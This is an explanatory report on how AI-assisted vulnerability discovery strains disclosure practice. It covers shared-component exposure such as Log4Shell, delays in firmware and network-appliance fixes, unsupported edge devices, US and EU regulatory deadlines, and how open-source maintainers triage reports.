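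Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and a core maintainer of the compiler for the programming language OCaml, argues that a flaw can become known even if nobody leaks it. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes his account of an OCaml security fix that developers shared for discussion. Discussion normally takes a few days, and a release follows within a week or two. This time, automated probes for that kind of flaw reached his website within about ten minutes. He also found that his own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that he could have exploited it well before the public patch.

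A hint helps by narrowing the search. Without one, an agent might have to examine 5,000 routines in a program. If a discussion or an odd-looking change points to 50 of them, the agent can make a hundred attempts at each with the same budget. PentesterLab (2026) describes two cases, in the Fastjson library and the WordPress publishing system, where knowing that a flaw existed was enough to find it.

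The probes are weaker evidence than Madhavapeddy's test with his own agents, because websites constantly receive automated probes for common kinds of flaw and the timing could be a coincidence. In the test, however, he knew that the flaw was real, while an outsider would have to follow many false clues. If his result holds generally, the kernel's rule protects less than it seems to, because an attacker who reads the public report can have an agent rebuild the demonstration it leaves out.

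### Shorter deadlines, slower reports and early access

One response is to shorten the deadlines. Himanshu Anand, whose case The Decoder reports, wants suppliers to start work on critical flaws as soon as a report arrives, and researchers to stop waiting 90 days. Madhavapeddy also calls for faster fixes and releases, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). A shorter deadline gives attackers less time to use a flaw that users don't know about. But it also makes maintainers put off other work, including other reports, and if they miss the deadline, users are left with a public flaw and no fix. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious bug suggests that projects often need less than 90 days, but in May that average could include only bugs that had already been fixed, not the slower cases still waiting for a patch.

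Pacing reports to the maintainers' capacity spreads disclosures out. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes, and slower reporting also gives them time to test each one. However, it delays both repair and publication. Until then, users can't take precautions against a flaw they haven't heard of, and they are exposed to anyone else who finds it. The delay adds little risk if rediscovery is rare, but if attackers run similar models on the same code, the finder may be holding back a warning about flaws that are already being exploited. A compromise is to pace only the less serious reports and send the dangerous ones at once, though somebody still has to sort them first.

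Giving defenders early access is meant to delay attackers instead. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 partners so that the makers of important software could search their own code first. This advantage lasts only until somebody releases a comparable model, which Anthropic expected to happen soon. Many models already on general release could find large numbers of flaws, and the results from GLM-5.3 showed that people could find serious ones without Anthropic's permission. Early access also leaves out small suppliers and volunteer projects that were not selected, along with their users. It can also cause fixes to bunch together, because companies that start searching in the same month are likely to release their fixes in the same season, and their customers then have to install them all.

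## How one flaw can expose many organisations at once

The third premise is that shared components expose many organisations to the same flaw. This matters because a hundred flaws published in one week would do limited damage if each affected a different small product. Shared components are the best-known cause of correlated exposure, but organisations can also become exposed together when separate programmers make the same mistake or when unrelated flaws become public at the same time.

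The invented image library is a shared component that put the same flaw in four products. An attacker may be able to use one exploit against all four with small changes, and the volunteers can repair the code for all four at once. Firmware, the software built into a device, can spread a flaw across several brands in the same way.

Products that share no code can still contain the same kind of mistake. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) studied npm, the collection from which JavaScript programmers download ready-made packages. Almost half of its 609 security advisories came from two campaigns. One produced 141 advisories in January 2017 about packages that downloaded files over an unencrypted connection. In the other, a researcher reported 120 cases of a mistake that lets outsiders reach files beyond the folder meant for them. Someone who knows what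 to look for can therefore find the same mistake in a hundred packages, and language models make such searches easier. But an attacker has to adapt the attack to each product, and every maintainer has to write a separate fix.

Unrelated flaws can expose many organisations at once if they are announced at about the same time. Suppose 1,000 firms are split evenly among ten unrelated suppliers, and every firm needs a month to install a fix. If one supplier announces a flaw each month, 100 firms are exposed at any time, but if all ten announce in the same month, all 1,000 are exposed at once. Attackers need ten different exploits to reach them all, so this kind of exposure is harder to use than a flaw in one shared component. Large monthly releases such as Microsoft's produce this kind of exposure.

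### The same average, with much worse months

Correlation between break-ins can make the worst months far worse without changing the average number. If each of 1,000 firms has an independent 1% chance of a break-in each month, there are 10 break-ins a month on average. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), which is about 3. Most months have between 7 and 13 break-ins, and a month with more than 20 would occur less than once in 50 years.

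Now suppose that 200 of the firms share one component, and that attackers exploit it in 5% of months and break into all 200 firms each time. No other firm has a break-in. The average is still 10 break-ins a month, because 5% of 200 is 10, but the standard deviation is 200 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 44. On average, 19 months out of 20 have no break-ins, and in the remaining month 200 firms need the same few specialists at once.

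If 160 of the 200 organisations have patched before the attack, only the other 40 are compromised. The average number compromised per month drops to 2, and the standard deviation to about 9. Bad months are just as frequent, but a fifth as many organisations are compromised in each.

This assumes that the same share of firms has patched before every attack. Suppose instead that automatic updates protect all 200 firms in four attacks out of five, and that the fifth is a zero-day. The firms are still protected 80% of the time and the average is still 2 break-ins a month, but the standard deviation is about 20, because all 200 are broken into at once in one month out of a hundred. The risk of simultaneous break-ins can therefore remain even when the average patching rate is high.

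Insurers care about correlated losses because they have to pay the claims even in bad months. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) models an insurer with 200 client firms, each with a 20% chance of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $40 million whether or not the losses are correlated. But when a common event, such as the discovery of a flaw in standard software, determines 30% of each firm's risk, the insurer has a non-negligible chance of losing $100 million.

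These models assume a degree of correlation, but the real degree is difficult to measure. Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguished correlation within a firm, where several of its systems fail together, from correlation across firms. A dishonest employee may damage many systems at one firm and none elsewhere, while a worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer, can damage many systems at many firms. They based their estimates on data from honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks.

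Böhme and colleagues report that attack activity tended to rise together at 35 sensors around the world. Their method allowed for extreme values occurring at the same time, which is the pattern that matters here. But the sensors were honeypots, decoys that record attempted attacks, so the data do not show how many real firms had the same flaw or what they lost. The twenty-year-old study is good evidence that attackers try many places at once, but much weaker evidence of how often many of those attempts succeed together.

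### Log4Shell

Log4Shell, which became public on 9 December 2021, is a clear example of a flaw in a shared component. It was in log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events. A feature that was on by default in many versions could treat part of a recorded message as an instruction to fetch and run code from elsewhere. Programs routinely record text that strangers send them, so an attacker often needed no account or password.

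Google (2021) counted 35,863 packages in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages, that had at least one version depending on the affected code as of 16 December. That was more than 8% of the collection. The count included packages that depended only on a companion component, which turned out to be safe. Without them, the figure on 19 December was just over 17,000 packages, or about 4%.

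Even 4% is unusually high. The average advisory for Maven Central affected 2% of packages, but the median affected less than 0.1%, because a few far-reaching advisories pulled up the average. AI may find more far-reaching flaws than this record suggests, because researchers choose important code to search, but even in a burst of a thousand flaws, most will probably affect far fewer packages than Log4Shell did.

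Log4j often lay deep inside other software. Only about 7,000 of the packages in Google's first count used it directly. The others got it through a chain of one or more other packages. In more than 80% of cases it was more than one level down, in most it was five levels down, and in a few it was nine. These depths are approximate because Google did not limit them to the component that had the flaw.

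Suppose a hospital's records system contains a tool for printing reports. The tool uses a spreadsheet library, which uses a library for compressed files, which uses a networking library, which uses log4j. The programmers who built the records system chose the printing tool but may never have heard of the other four components. Their list of components would not mention log4j, and the hospital would know even less about what the system contains.

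Dontje recalls that nearly every organisation had log4j somewhere, but the scans they used to catalogue their software did not list it, so defenders had to find out whether they had the library before they could plan a response. "Nearly every" is a practitioner's impression, but it describes organisations, whereas Google counted packages. Google also left out Java programs that suppliers distribute outside the collection, which include many of the finished products that organisations buy.

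### What a software inventory can do

A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every component of a product and its version, including indirect components. A hospital that has one for each of its products can search them all for log4j in minutes, instead of writing to every supplier and waiting for replies. It can then start to isolate or repair the affected systems that day.

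The inventory has to describe the copy that is running. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that installing the same npm package on two machines, or on two dates, can bring in different versions of its dependencies. A list made in January may therefore be wrong by March. The tools also have to check indirect dependencies, meaning the packages that other packages bring in. When their study appeared in 2019, npm's warning tool checked only the packages a developer had chosen directly. A tool with that limit would have missed log4j in most of the packages Google counted.

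An inventory also doesn't help with a flaw that nobody has announced. According to Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information*, maintainers often fix library flaws without telling downstream users. The hospital may have a complete inventory that includes the faulty version and no reason to look it up. When flaws are public, the hospital may instead have too many matches to check, because an inventory shows that a component is present but not whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. If it compares a thorough inventory with a few thousand new CVEs, somebody will have to review a long list of matches, many of them harmless.

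### How concentrated the shared code is

Zimmermann and colleagues measured concentration in npm by each package's reach, the number of other packages that depend on it directly or indirectly. When their data ended in April 2018, npm held 676,539 packages. The five packages with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 others depending on them, or 20% to 25% of npm. The average package used only 2.8 others directly, but about 80 when indirect dependencies were included.

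The number of npm packages with at least ten others depending on them also rose, from about 9,500 in 2015 to about 24,500 in 2018, although part of the increase reflects npm's growth. Such dependence can cause widespread disruption even without an attack. In March 2016, a large share of npm's packages became unavailable when one small package they needed, left-pad, was removed.

Newer measurements show that package collections differ widely. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025) compares the number of packages that projects choose with the number they end up with, across ten collections. In Maven, 28% of projects had more than ten times as many dependencies as they had chosen, compared with 14% in RubyGems and 12% in npm. In five other collections, including PyPI for Python and Cargo for Rust, no project in the sample exceeded that ratio. The largest npm project pulled in 785 packages,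 so a minority of very large projects probably accounts for much of npm's high average.

This measure mostly shows how much of a program its developers never chose, and doesn't directly show how many programs share the same parts. If every project pulled in 500 packages that nobody else used, a flaw in one package would expose only one project. Evidence on sharing has to come from the links between packages. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (2025) maps 1.3 million nodes and 20.9 million links, and identifies central libraries as possible weak points for the whole collection.

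Packages can inherit known flaws through these links. Zimmermann and colleagues found that for most of the period they studied, between 30% and 40% of npm (JavaScript) packages relied on code with a publicly known, unfixed flaw. *Decoding Dependency Risks* (2025) reports that 65% of the latest releases in its Maven (Java) data had known flaws, either their own or inherited. The studies define an affected package differently, so the higher Maven figure doesn't show that flaws are more common in Java packages than in JavaScript ones.

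All of these studies count packages, and a package that only its author uses counts as much as one that every bank uses. They also count a dependency whether or not the program ever runs the faulty part. If two thirds of Java releases were open to attack in practice, break-ins would be far more common than they are. The counts establish that a flaw in a central library can reach a large share of other software, but not how many organisations an attacker could break into through it.

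### The argument against monoculture

People worried about shared code before package collections grew this large. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered society. They borrowed a comparison from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every farmer plants the same variety. Geer later wrote in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* that credit for the word "monoculture" in this sense probably belongs to the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest, who used it in 1997.

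The 2003 paper "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" describes two kinds of attack that could threaten a whole society. One hits a unique and indispensable target, such as the computers that handle emergency calls. The other spreads from machine to machine without control. A society can concentrate its defences around a few unique targets, but not around every office and home computer. At the time, Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because attackers hardly had to guess what the next computer would be running.

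Spare equipment protects against random breakdowns, but a backup server with the same flaw as the main one falls to the same attack. Geer and colleagues concluded that only a mix of different kinds of system limits such an attack. They doubted that patching would be enough. Slammer used a flaw for which a fix had existed for six months, and Nimda could spread through any of five flaws, so fixing four of them still left a user exposed. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government, and wrote that this would remove the monoculture risk.

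The trade association that published the report had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance for years, which is a reason to read its remedies with care. The reasoning about shared flaws doesn't depend on who published it, and it applies equally to an open-source library that no company owns. A 50% limit would reduce the risk but not remove it. The table shows this by splitting the 200 firms from the earlier example between two components.

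| How the 200 firms are arranged | Average break-ins a month | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All use one component, attacked in 5% of months | 10 | 44 |
| 100 use each of two components, attacked independently in 5% of months | 10 | 31 |
| The same, but half the attacks on either component also work on the other | 10 | 37 |
| 100 use each of two components, attacked independently in 10% of months | 20 | 42 |

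The second row illustrates the argument for diversity. The average stays the same, but a typical bad month affects 100 firms instead of 200, and all 200 are hit in the same month only about once in 400 months. But bad months come nearly twice as often. The last two rows correspond to the main objections.

### More scrutiny, one fix and the same mistakes

Shared code gets more scrutiny. If two libraries split the maintainers and reviewers who would otherwise work on one, each may contain more flaws that attackers can use. In the table's last row, each component is attacked twice as often as the single one was. The firms suffer twice as many break-ins on average, and nearly four times as many months have at least one. All 200 firms are broken into together in 1% of months instead of 5%, so diversity still prevents most of the worst months, but it increases the total damage.

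It is less clear how much scrutiny popular code gets. The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for years in OpenSSL, which was very widely used, and many other popular libraries have only two or three maintainers. AI should also narrow the gap in scrutiny between popular and obscure code, because it makes searching obscure libraries for flaws practical. Attackers can use it too, so rarely used products are losing some of the protection they had when few people examined them.

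Shared code also has the advantage that one fix serves everybody. The log4j maintainers could repair the library once, whereas the 141 npm packages with insecure downloads each needed their own change. But Log4Shell showed how slowly a single fix can spread. Google explains that Java packages commonly specify an exact version of a dependency, so somebody often has to update each package in the chain by hand, starting with the deepest. After less than a week, 13% of the packages in the first count had a safe version. For earlier critical flaws in the collection, fewer than half of the affected packages had ever got one.

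In npm, developers more often accept any recent version of a dependency, so a fix can reach a program the next time somebody builds it. Malicious code can spread just as easily in the same way. In July 2018 an attacker used a maintainer's stolen login to publish a malicious version of eslint-scope, a popular programming tool, that tried to send users' files to a remote server.

The objection in the table's third row is that separately written programs may still fail together. The classic evidence is Knight and Leveson's 1980s experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They tested a method in which several teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer is used. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes.

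Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all used the same specification but worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a version they trusted. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

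Yet in 1,255 tests at least two versions failed together. If the failures had been independent, each version's own failure rate would have led to only about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults in the programs involved more than one version. For example, several students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, and more than one remembered the case of zero degrees but forgot 180. They hadn't copied each other, but the problem made this mistake easy to make.

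Supporters of the method attacked the study. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their experiment and claims. They had originally concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, and that the result may not extend to other programs. The versions were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

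The same data also give some support for diversity. At least one version failed in about 16,500 of the tests, and in 92% of those only one did, although a single unreliable version accounts for more than half of these lone failures. If 27 firms had each used a different version, most of these tests would have caused a failure at only one firm. But an attacker who learns of an input that breaks eight versions can deliberately send it to everyone, so shared failures matter more in security than their low frequency in random tests suggests. Two programs that give a wrong answer to the same input may not both be open to a break-in, though.

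The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost used to be a major obstacle to writing several versions of a program, and that people have begun to experiment now that language models make programs cheap. Twenty versions from one model might share more mistakes than twenty from different people, because the same training produced them all. This is a guess, but repeating the 1980s experiment with current models could test it.

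### When diversity helps

Software diversity helps only if the alternatives differ in the part that contains the flaw. By 2019, Böhme and colleagues thought Microsoft's dominance had become less of a concern, since other operating systems had gained market share and the mobile market was split. But they remained worried about libraries such as zlib, which compresses data, and OpenSSL, because products on every platform use them. A bank that buys servers from three suppliers to spread its risk may receive the same library three times, and it can't easily find out without an inventory of the software on them.

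Some diversity is possible without writing a second program. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports Microsoft's March 2006 announcement that it would add code-scrambling to Windows Vista. Scrambling puts parts of a program at different memory positions on different machines, so an exploit that relies on a fixed position fails on most of them. The machines still share one code base, one group of maintainers and one fix. Scrambling also doesn't protect against a flaw like Log4Shell, where the attacker uses a feature of the program and doesn't need to know where anything is in memory.

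Within a single organisation, the benefit of using different products depends on how they fit together. Suppose a firm uses two unrelated products, and attackers can exploit each in 5% of months. If breaking either one gives access to the same files, the firm's monthly risk rises to nearly 10%, because attackers have a second way in. If one product stands behind the other and attackers must break both, the risk falls to 0.25%. If the products do the same job at separate sites, the firm will have more break-ins than if both sites used the same product, but it will seldom lose both at once.

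When organisations use different software, a single flaw exposes fewer of them at once, but most of this benefit goes to other people. A hospital that chooses a less common records system has to pay for extra training and finds it harder to connect with other hospitals' systems. Its own chance of a break-in may not fall, but the region is more likely to have a hospital still open when an attack closes others. This is why Geer and colleagues wanted governments to enforce diversity through regulation and their own purchasing. Insurers could offer a weaker incentive. Böhme and colleagues suggest that precise pricing would make diverse risks cheaper to insure, but insurers would first need to know which clients share which components.

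## Why flaws in firmware and network appliances stay open longer

A bank that runs Windows on half its servers and Linux on the rest may have the same firmware under both, such as the code that starts a computer before its operating system loads. Owners rarely choose their firmware and usually depend on the company whose name is on the device for a fix. Correlated exposure from a flaw in shared firmware can last for months on devices that still get updates and for years on those that don't.

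### How a fix gets from a supplier to an owner

A firmware fix may have to pass through several companies. The chip maker supplies a software kit with its chips. A specialist firmware supplier may write another layer, such as the start-up code. The device maker adds its own code, tests the combination and sells the device under its own brand. The owner then has to install any update. A fix can wait at each step because somebody is busy, has lost track of which models contain the code, or no longer supports them. One supplier's mistake can also affect many brands. TechRadar's *Realtek vulnerabilities compromise hundreds of thousands of routers, IoT devices* reports that researchers found more than a dozen flaws in the kit for Realtek's chips in 2021, affecting over 65 hardware makers.

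A 2025 flaw in firmware from AMI, a US company that supplies many computer makers, clearly illustrates the delays. The flaw was in the code for baseboard management controllers, small separate computers inside servers that let administrators control the server remotely and even reinstall its operating system. It let an outsider skip the login. According to SecurityWeek, AMI's controllers are in millions of devices.

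AMI released its fix on 11 March (The Hacker News, 2025), but server owners couldn't install it until their own supplier had built it into an update. According to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*, Hewlett Packard Enterprise had an update for one of its systems the same month, Lenovo took until 17 April, and Asus's updates for four motherboards were only a few weeks old when CISA warned of attacks. At least 13 manufacturers, including these three, are known to use AMI's code, though not all of their products necessarily had the flaw.

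CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, according to MITRE's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official record. By then, attackers had been able to study the fix for 15 weeks, while some owners had been able to install it only in the last few of those weeks, and doing so meant taking servers out of use. A break-in of this kind is also hard to notice because the controller runs beneath the operating system, out of reach of antivirus programs, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium, which found the flaw and sells firmware security tools, warns that attackers could trap thousands of servers in endless restarts, but this is a possibility rather than a recorded attack.

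Customers may hear very little about a flaw while they wait for a fix. On 8 April 2026 the CERT Coordination Center began telling companies privately about a way around Secure Boot, which checks that only approved software runs while a computer starts. AMI confirmed the next day that the flaw affected its code. Gigabyte, which uses that code in its motherboards, had tested AMI's fix by 8 July and planned to release it before 14 July. CERT Coordination Center's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (2026) came out on 8 September, five months after the first notices. Of the 22 companies it lists, four had affected products, two did not, and 16 had an unknown status. Some of those 16 may have been unaffected, but their customers couldn't tell whether they were.

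Gigabyte's planned firmware release came eight weeks before the public notice, so an attacker who compared the old and new versions could have learned of the flaw before most owners did. Attackers need administrator-level control of the machine before they can use this flaw. But code that they plant this way can sometimes survive a reinstallation of the operating system, which makes an intruder much harder to remove.

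Sometimes a supplier's fix doesn't reach the devices that need it. CERT Coordination Center's *SMM callout vulnerabilities identified in Gigabyte UEFI firmware modules* (2025) describes four flaws that were still in Gigabyte's firmware, although AMI said it had already fixed them and told its customers about them under confidentiality agreements. Lemos reports in *Firmware vulnerabilities continue to plague supply chain* that AMI's fixes were years old by then. Confidential notices keep details from attackers, but they also keep device owners from learning about a flaw and asking the device maker why it is still there.

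### Why attackers go after firewalls and routers

Network appliances are devices such as firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways that sit between an organisation and the internet. They have to accept traffic from strangers, so an attacker can reach them without first tricking an employee. They also handle passwords and internal traffic, and whoever controls one can use it to reach the machines behind it. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, note that most of them lack the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, so an intruder can stay for a long time. Updating an appliance often means restarting it, and an office with only one firewall loses its connection during the restart.

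Exploits for these systems are also relatively cheap. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, puts the price at $30,000 to $100,000, a third to a tenth of the price of a browser or phone exploit.

Networking gear accounted for 27% of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first three quarters of 2026, a slight increase, according to *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, a newsletter from Cisco's research group Talos (Rosendahl, 2026). Its share of VulnCheck's longer list for 2025 was about 20%, or 181 of the 884 flaws added that year (VulnCheck, 2026). The two lists have different rules for what to include, so the gap doesn't measure a trend. Both shares may be too low, because attacks on devices that nobody monitors often go unseen. Charrier and colleagues think their own count for 2025, 14 zero-days in such devices out of 90 in all products, is an underestimate for this reason.

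VulnCheck's *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026) breaks down the 181 flaws by device type and support status. Wireless routers had 72 and firewalls had 22. VulnCheck classed a device as "end of life" if its maker had declared it so or hadn't updated it for five years, and as "likely end of life" after two years without an update. Together, these two groups had 42.5% of the flaws. Supported devices had 53%, so owners who replaced every old device would still have faced more than half of the flaws.

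Botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices controlled by criminals, targeted 35 of the 181 flaws, 30 of them in routers. VulnCheck says 65% of these 35 were in unsupported or probably unsupported devices, but its own counts (21 of 35) give 60%. A hijacked home router can be used to attack others, but it seldom gives attackers a way into a bank unless a bank employee works from home through it. VulnCheck linked only seven of the 181 flaws to ransomware campaigns, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. All seven were in business equipment made by Fortinet, SonicWall, Ivanti and Citrix. Compared with the botnet flaws, these seven are better evidence that attackers could get into many organisations at once through their appliances.

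### How well AI can search firmware

Makers usually ship firmware only as compiled code, which consists of the processor's instructions without the names and comments that explain what each part of the source code does. A researcher can turn these instructions back into rough source code with a decompiler. A language model can then search the result much as it searches open-source code, though it first has to work out what each routine is for.

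The most direct evidence that AI-assisted firmware analysis finds real flaws is *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025), in which a researcher describes using AI to help take apart a home camera's firmware. The work began as a casual weekend project and found several flaws in a model with about 25,000 cameras directly exposed to the internet. The researcher gave the AI many steps that would otherwise have been manual, partly to see whether it made such research accessible to less experienced people. The result is good evidence that AI speeds up an expert, but weaker evidence that it helps beginners, because an expert chose the steps.

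Other tests cover parts of the job. Binarly (2026), which sells firmware analysis, reports that its AI-guided method found a flaw that people had already found by hand. This shows that the method can work, but developers who know the answer can steer a system towards it, even unintentionally. In *No Spec, No Problem*, Aznarez and Borgogno (2026) used AI to work out a processor's undocumented instruction set, which used to take months, so that a standard tool could read its firmware. Some makers encrypt their firmware to keep people out, but Bishop Fox's *Testing Whether an AI Agent Can Reverse-Engineer Firmware Encryption* reports that one of the company's senior researchers had already cracked a SonicWall format by hand.

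None of these tests gives a rate, such as how many flaws a model finds in a hundred devices or how many of its reports are false. The evidence is therefore much thinner than for open-source code. It probably also understates what AI can do now, because much stronger models have come out since the camera project. Attackers don't publish their results, but Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck believes they already run fully automated analysis on copies of appliance software. MalwareTips' *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* also reports her view that much of this code has hardly changed in about a decade.

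Device makers have an advantage over outsiders in finding flaws because they have the source code. SonicWall's *Finding Vulnerabilities at Scale* describes how the company searches its own code with AI. A model asked to find flaws in a single file returns dozens, most of them theoretical, unreachable or invented, so SonicWall filters them in nine stages. An outsider has to do the same filtering with less information. There is little evidence so far that AI-found flaws have led to attacks on appliances. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 14 AI-found flaws with confirmed attacks, and the products it names include Windows, Linux and website software but no router or firewall.

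### Devices that nobody will fix

A device reaches the end of support when its maker stops checking it for defects and issuing fixes. Any flaw discovered after that stays open until the owner removes the device or blocks access to the faulty part. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), written with the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that government-backed attackers use unsupported devices to get into the modern systems behind them.

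Suppose people find three serious flaws a year in one design of router. An owner who installs each fix after 60 days has, on average, about half a flaw open (3 × 60/365). An unsupported router of the same design accumulates three open flaws after one year and fifteen after five. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, the first router's average rises to about one, and the unsupported router has thirty after five years. A single flaw may be enough for a break-in, but an attacker with thirty to choose from is more likely to find an easy one. Fixes for newer models can make this worse, because they may reveal a flaw that the old model shares.

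Owners may have trouble finding out about these flaws. VulnCheck describes one in a D-Link home router that had a public exploit as early as July 2015. The flaw got a CVE number only in mid-2025, after the Shadowserver Foundation, which runs decoy systems, had detected attacks. In June 2026 the chip maker AMD declined to issue a CVE number for a flaw because the affected products were past the end of security support. CERT Coordination Center's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) lists an AMD program as vulnerable but marks AMD itself "Not Affected", so anyone who checked only that label would think the old machines were safe.

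CISA's list of exploited flaws has a similar gap. It includes only 43 of VulnCheck's 181 flaws, partly because CISA lists a flaw only if it has a clear remedy, and flaws in abandoned devices often have none. An agency that works only from this list could miss attacks on its oldest equipment.

### Deadlines in the United States and the EU

Governments have begun to set rules for both owners and makers of network devices. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02, issued on 5 February 2026, orders US federal civilian agencies to find and replace unsupported devices at the edge of their networks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on the makers of products that connect to a network, including routers and firewalls.

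| Date | Measure | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | BOD 26-02 | Install available updates at once, unless this would break essential functions |
| May 2026 | BOD 26-02 | List unsupported edge devices |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Makers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| February 2027 | BOD 26-02 | Remove devices whose support has already ended |
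| August 2027 | BOD 26-02 | Remove the remaining unsupported devices identified |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Most other duties begin, including fixing flaws during the support period |
| February 2028 | BOD 26-02 | Have a continuous process for tracking such devices |

Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* describes the directive's first steps. SANS, a security training organisation, called the timetable generous given the attacks already under way. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the directive also covers network hardware and hosted services that agencies obtain through contractors. It doesn't bind hospitals, banks or local governments.

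Even the agencies may miss the deadlines. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports an inspector general's finding that CISA cannot compel agencies to carry out its directives. More than 75% of agencies had missed a deadline in an earlier directive on cloud security. Replacing hardware is a different job, but this record is a reason to doubt that agencies will remove every unsupported device by August 2027.

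Under the EU law, a maker that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, as itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. *Get Ready* (2026), a guide by the law firm Skadden, suggests these reports may put more pressure on companies to fix the flaws.

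According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, makers must report attacks on old products even after support ends, but they have to handle flaws only during the support period. Products put on the market before 11 December 2027 are mostly exempt from the rest of the law unless they are substantially modified later. The maker of an abandoned router may therefore have to tell the authorities that criminals are attacking it, but have no duty under this law to fix it. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes makers as responsible for a product's "full operational lifecycle", but the law firm Matheson agrees with Addleshaw Goddard that the duty to fix ends with support.

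The law requires new products to be supported for at least five years, unless people are likely to use them for less time, according to Sorena AI (2026). A hospital that buys a firewall in 2028 and keeps it for ten years could still go without fixes for five of them. The law will shorten the time that future devices go without fixes, but it does little about devices already in use.

### The cost of replacement and what owners can do meanwhile

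Replacing a device can be slow and expensive. The owner has to find the money, choose a new model, copy years of settings and interrupt the network, often while the old device still appears to work. *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Life Edge Devices Within 18 Months* advises starting the process 12 to 18 months before support ends, to leave time for budget approval and purchasing. A small clinic might benefit more from spending the money on backups or staff. The new device will also have flaws, as the 53% in supported devices suggests.

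This is a good argument against replacing everything at once, but a weaker one for keeping an unsupported firewall that faces the internet. Owners usually know in advance when support will end, and those who wait may have to replace the device during an attack, which is harder than a planned replacement. In 2025 CISA ordered agencies to check certain Cisco firewalls for intruders, disconnect those past the end of support and upgrade the rest.

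Owners who can't yet replace a device can still reduce the risk. CISA recommends installing the last version the maker released, which at least includes the fixes made up to then. Forescout, a security company, advises turning off remote administration where possible, restricting who can log in and watching the device's traffic for anything unusual. Server owners can put management controllers on a separate network that the internet can't reach, which would have kept most outsiders from reaching the AMI flaw.

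These measures work best when outsiders don't need the faulty part. The owner of a home router can close its settings page to the internet without disrupting anyone. But a remote-access gateway has to show its login page to the internet so that staff can connect. If the flaw is in that page, the owner must either leave it exposed or cut off everyone who connects remotely.

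## Whether open-source maintainers can turn reports into fixes

Unlike abandoned routers, most widely used open-source libraries still have maintainers to fix them. The fourth premise is that people write and install fixes too slowly. The claim about writing fixes depends on whether these maintainers can keep up with AI-assisted reports. In 2026 some well-staffed projects fixed their worst flaws within weeks, but most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects have no known fix.

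### Where the time goes

When someone reports a flaw in curl, the data-transfer program, a member of the security team first replies to confirm that a person has seen the report. The team then investigates and either accepts the claim or explains why not, according to curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Stenberg, the project's leader, agrees with the CNCF that this assessment takes hours to days per report. Better reports take longer, presumably because the team has to trace a plausible claim through the code but can quickly disprove an invented one. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

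The hardest part is often deciding whether a real bug is also a security flaw. Maintainers have to work out whether an attacker could trigger it and whether the documentation already warns users about it. Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly letter of 18 April that he had confirmed a seventh flaw for the next release, then decided it was just a bug. Arguments about this can continue for months after the fix. In December 2025 the curl team fixed a mistake in how curl checked certain malformed addresses, and decided it didn't deserve a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which helps run the CVE catalogue. MITRE asked the team for its reasons three times before ruling in the team's favour on 24 June.

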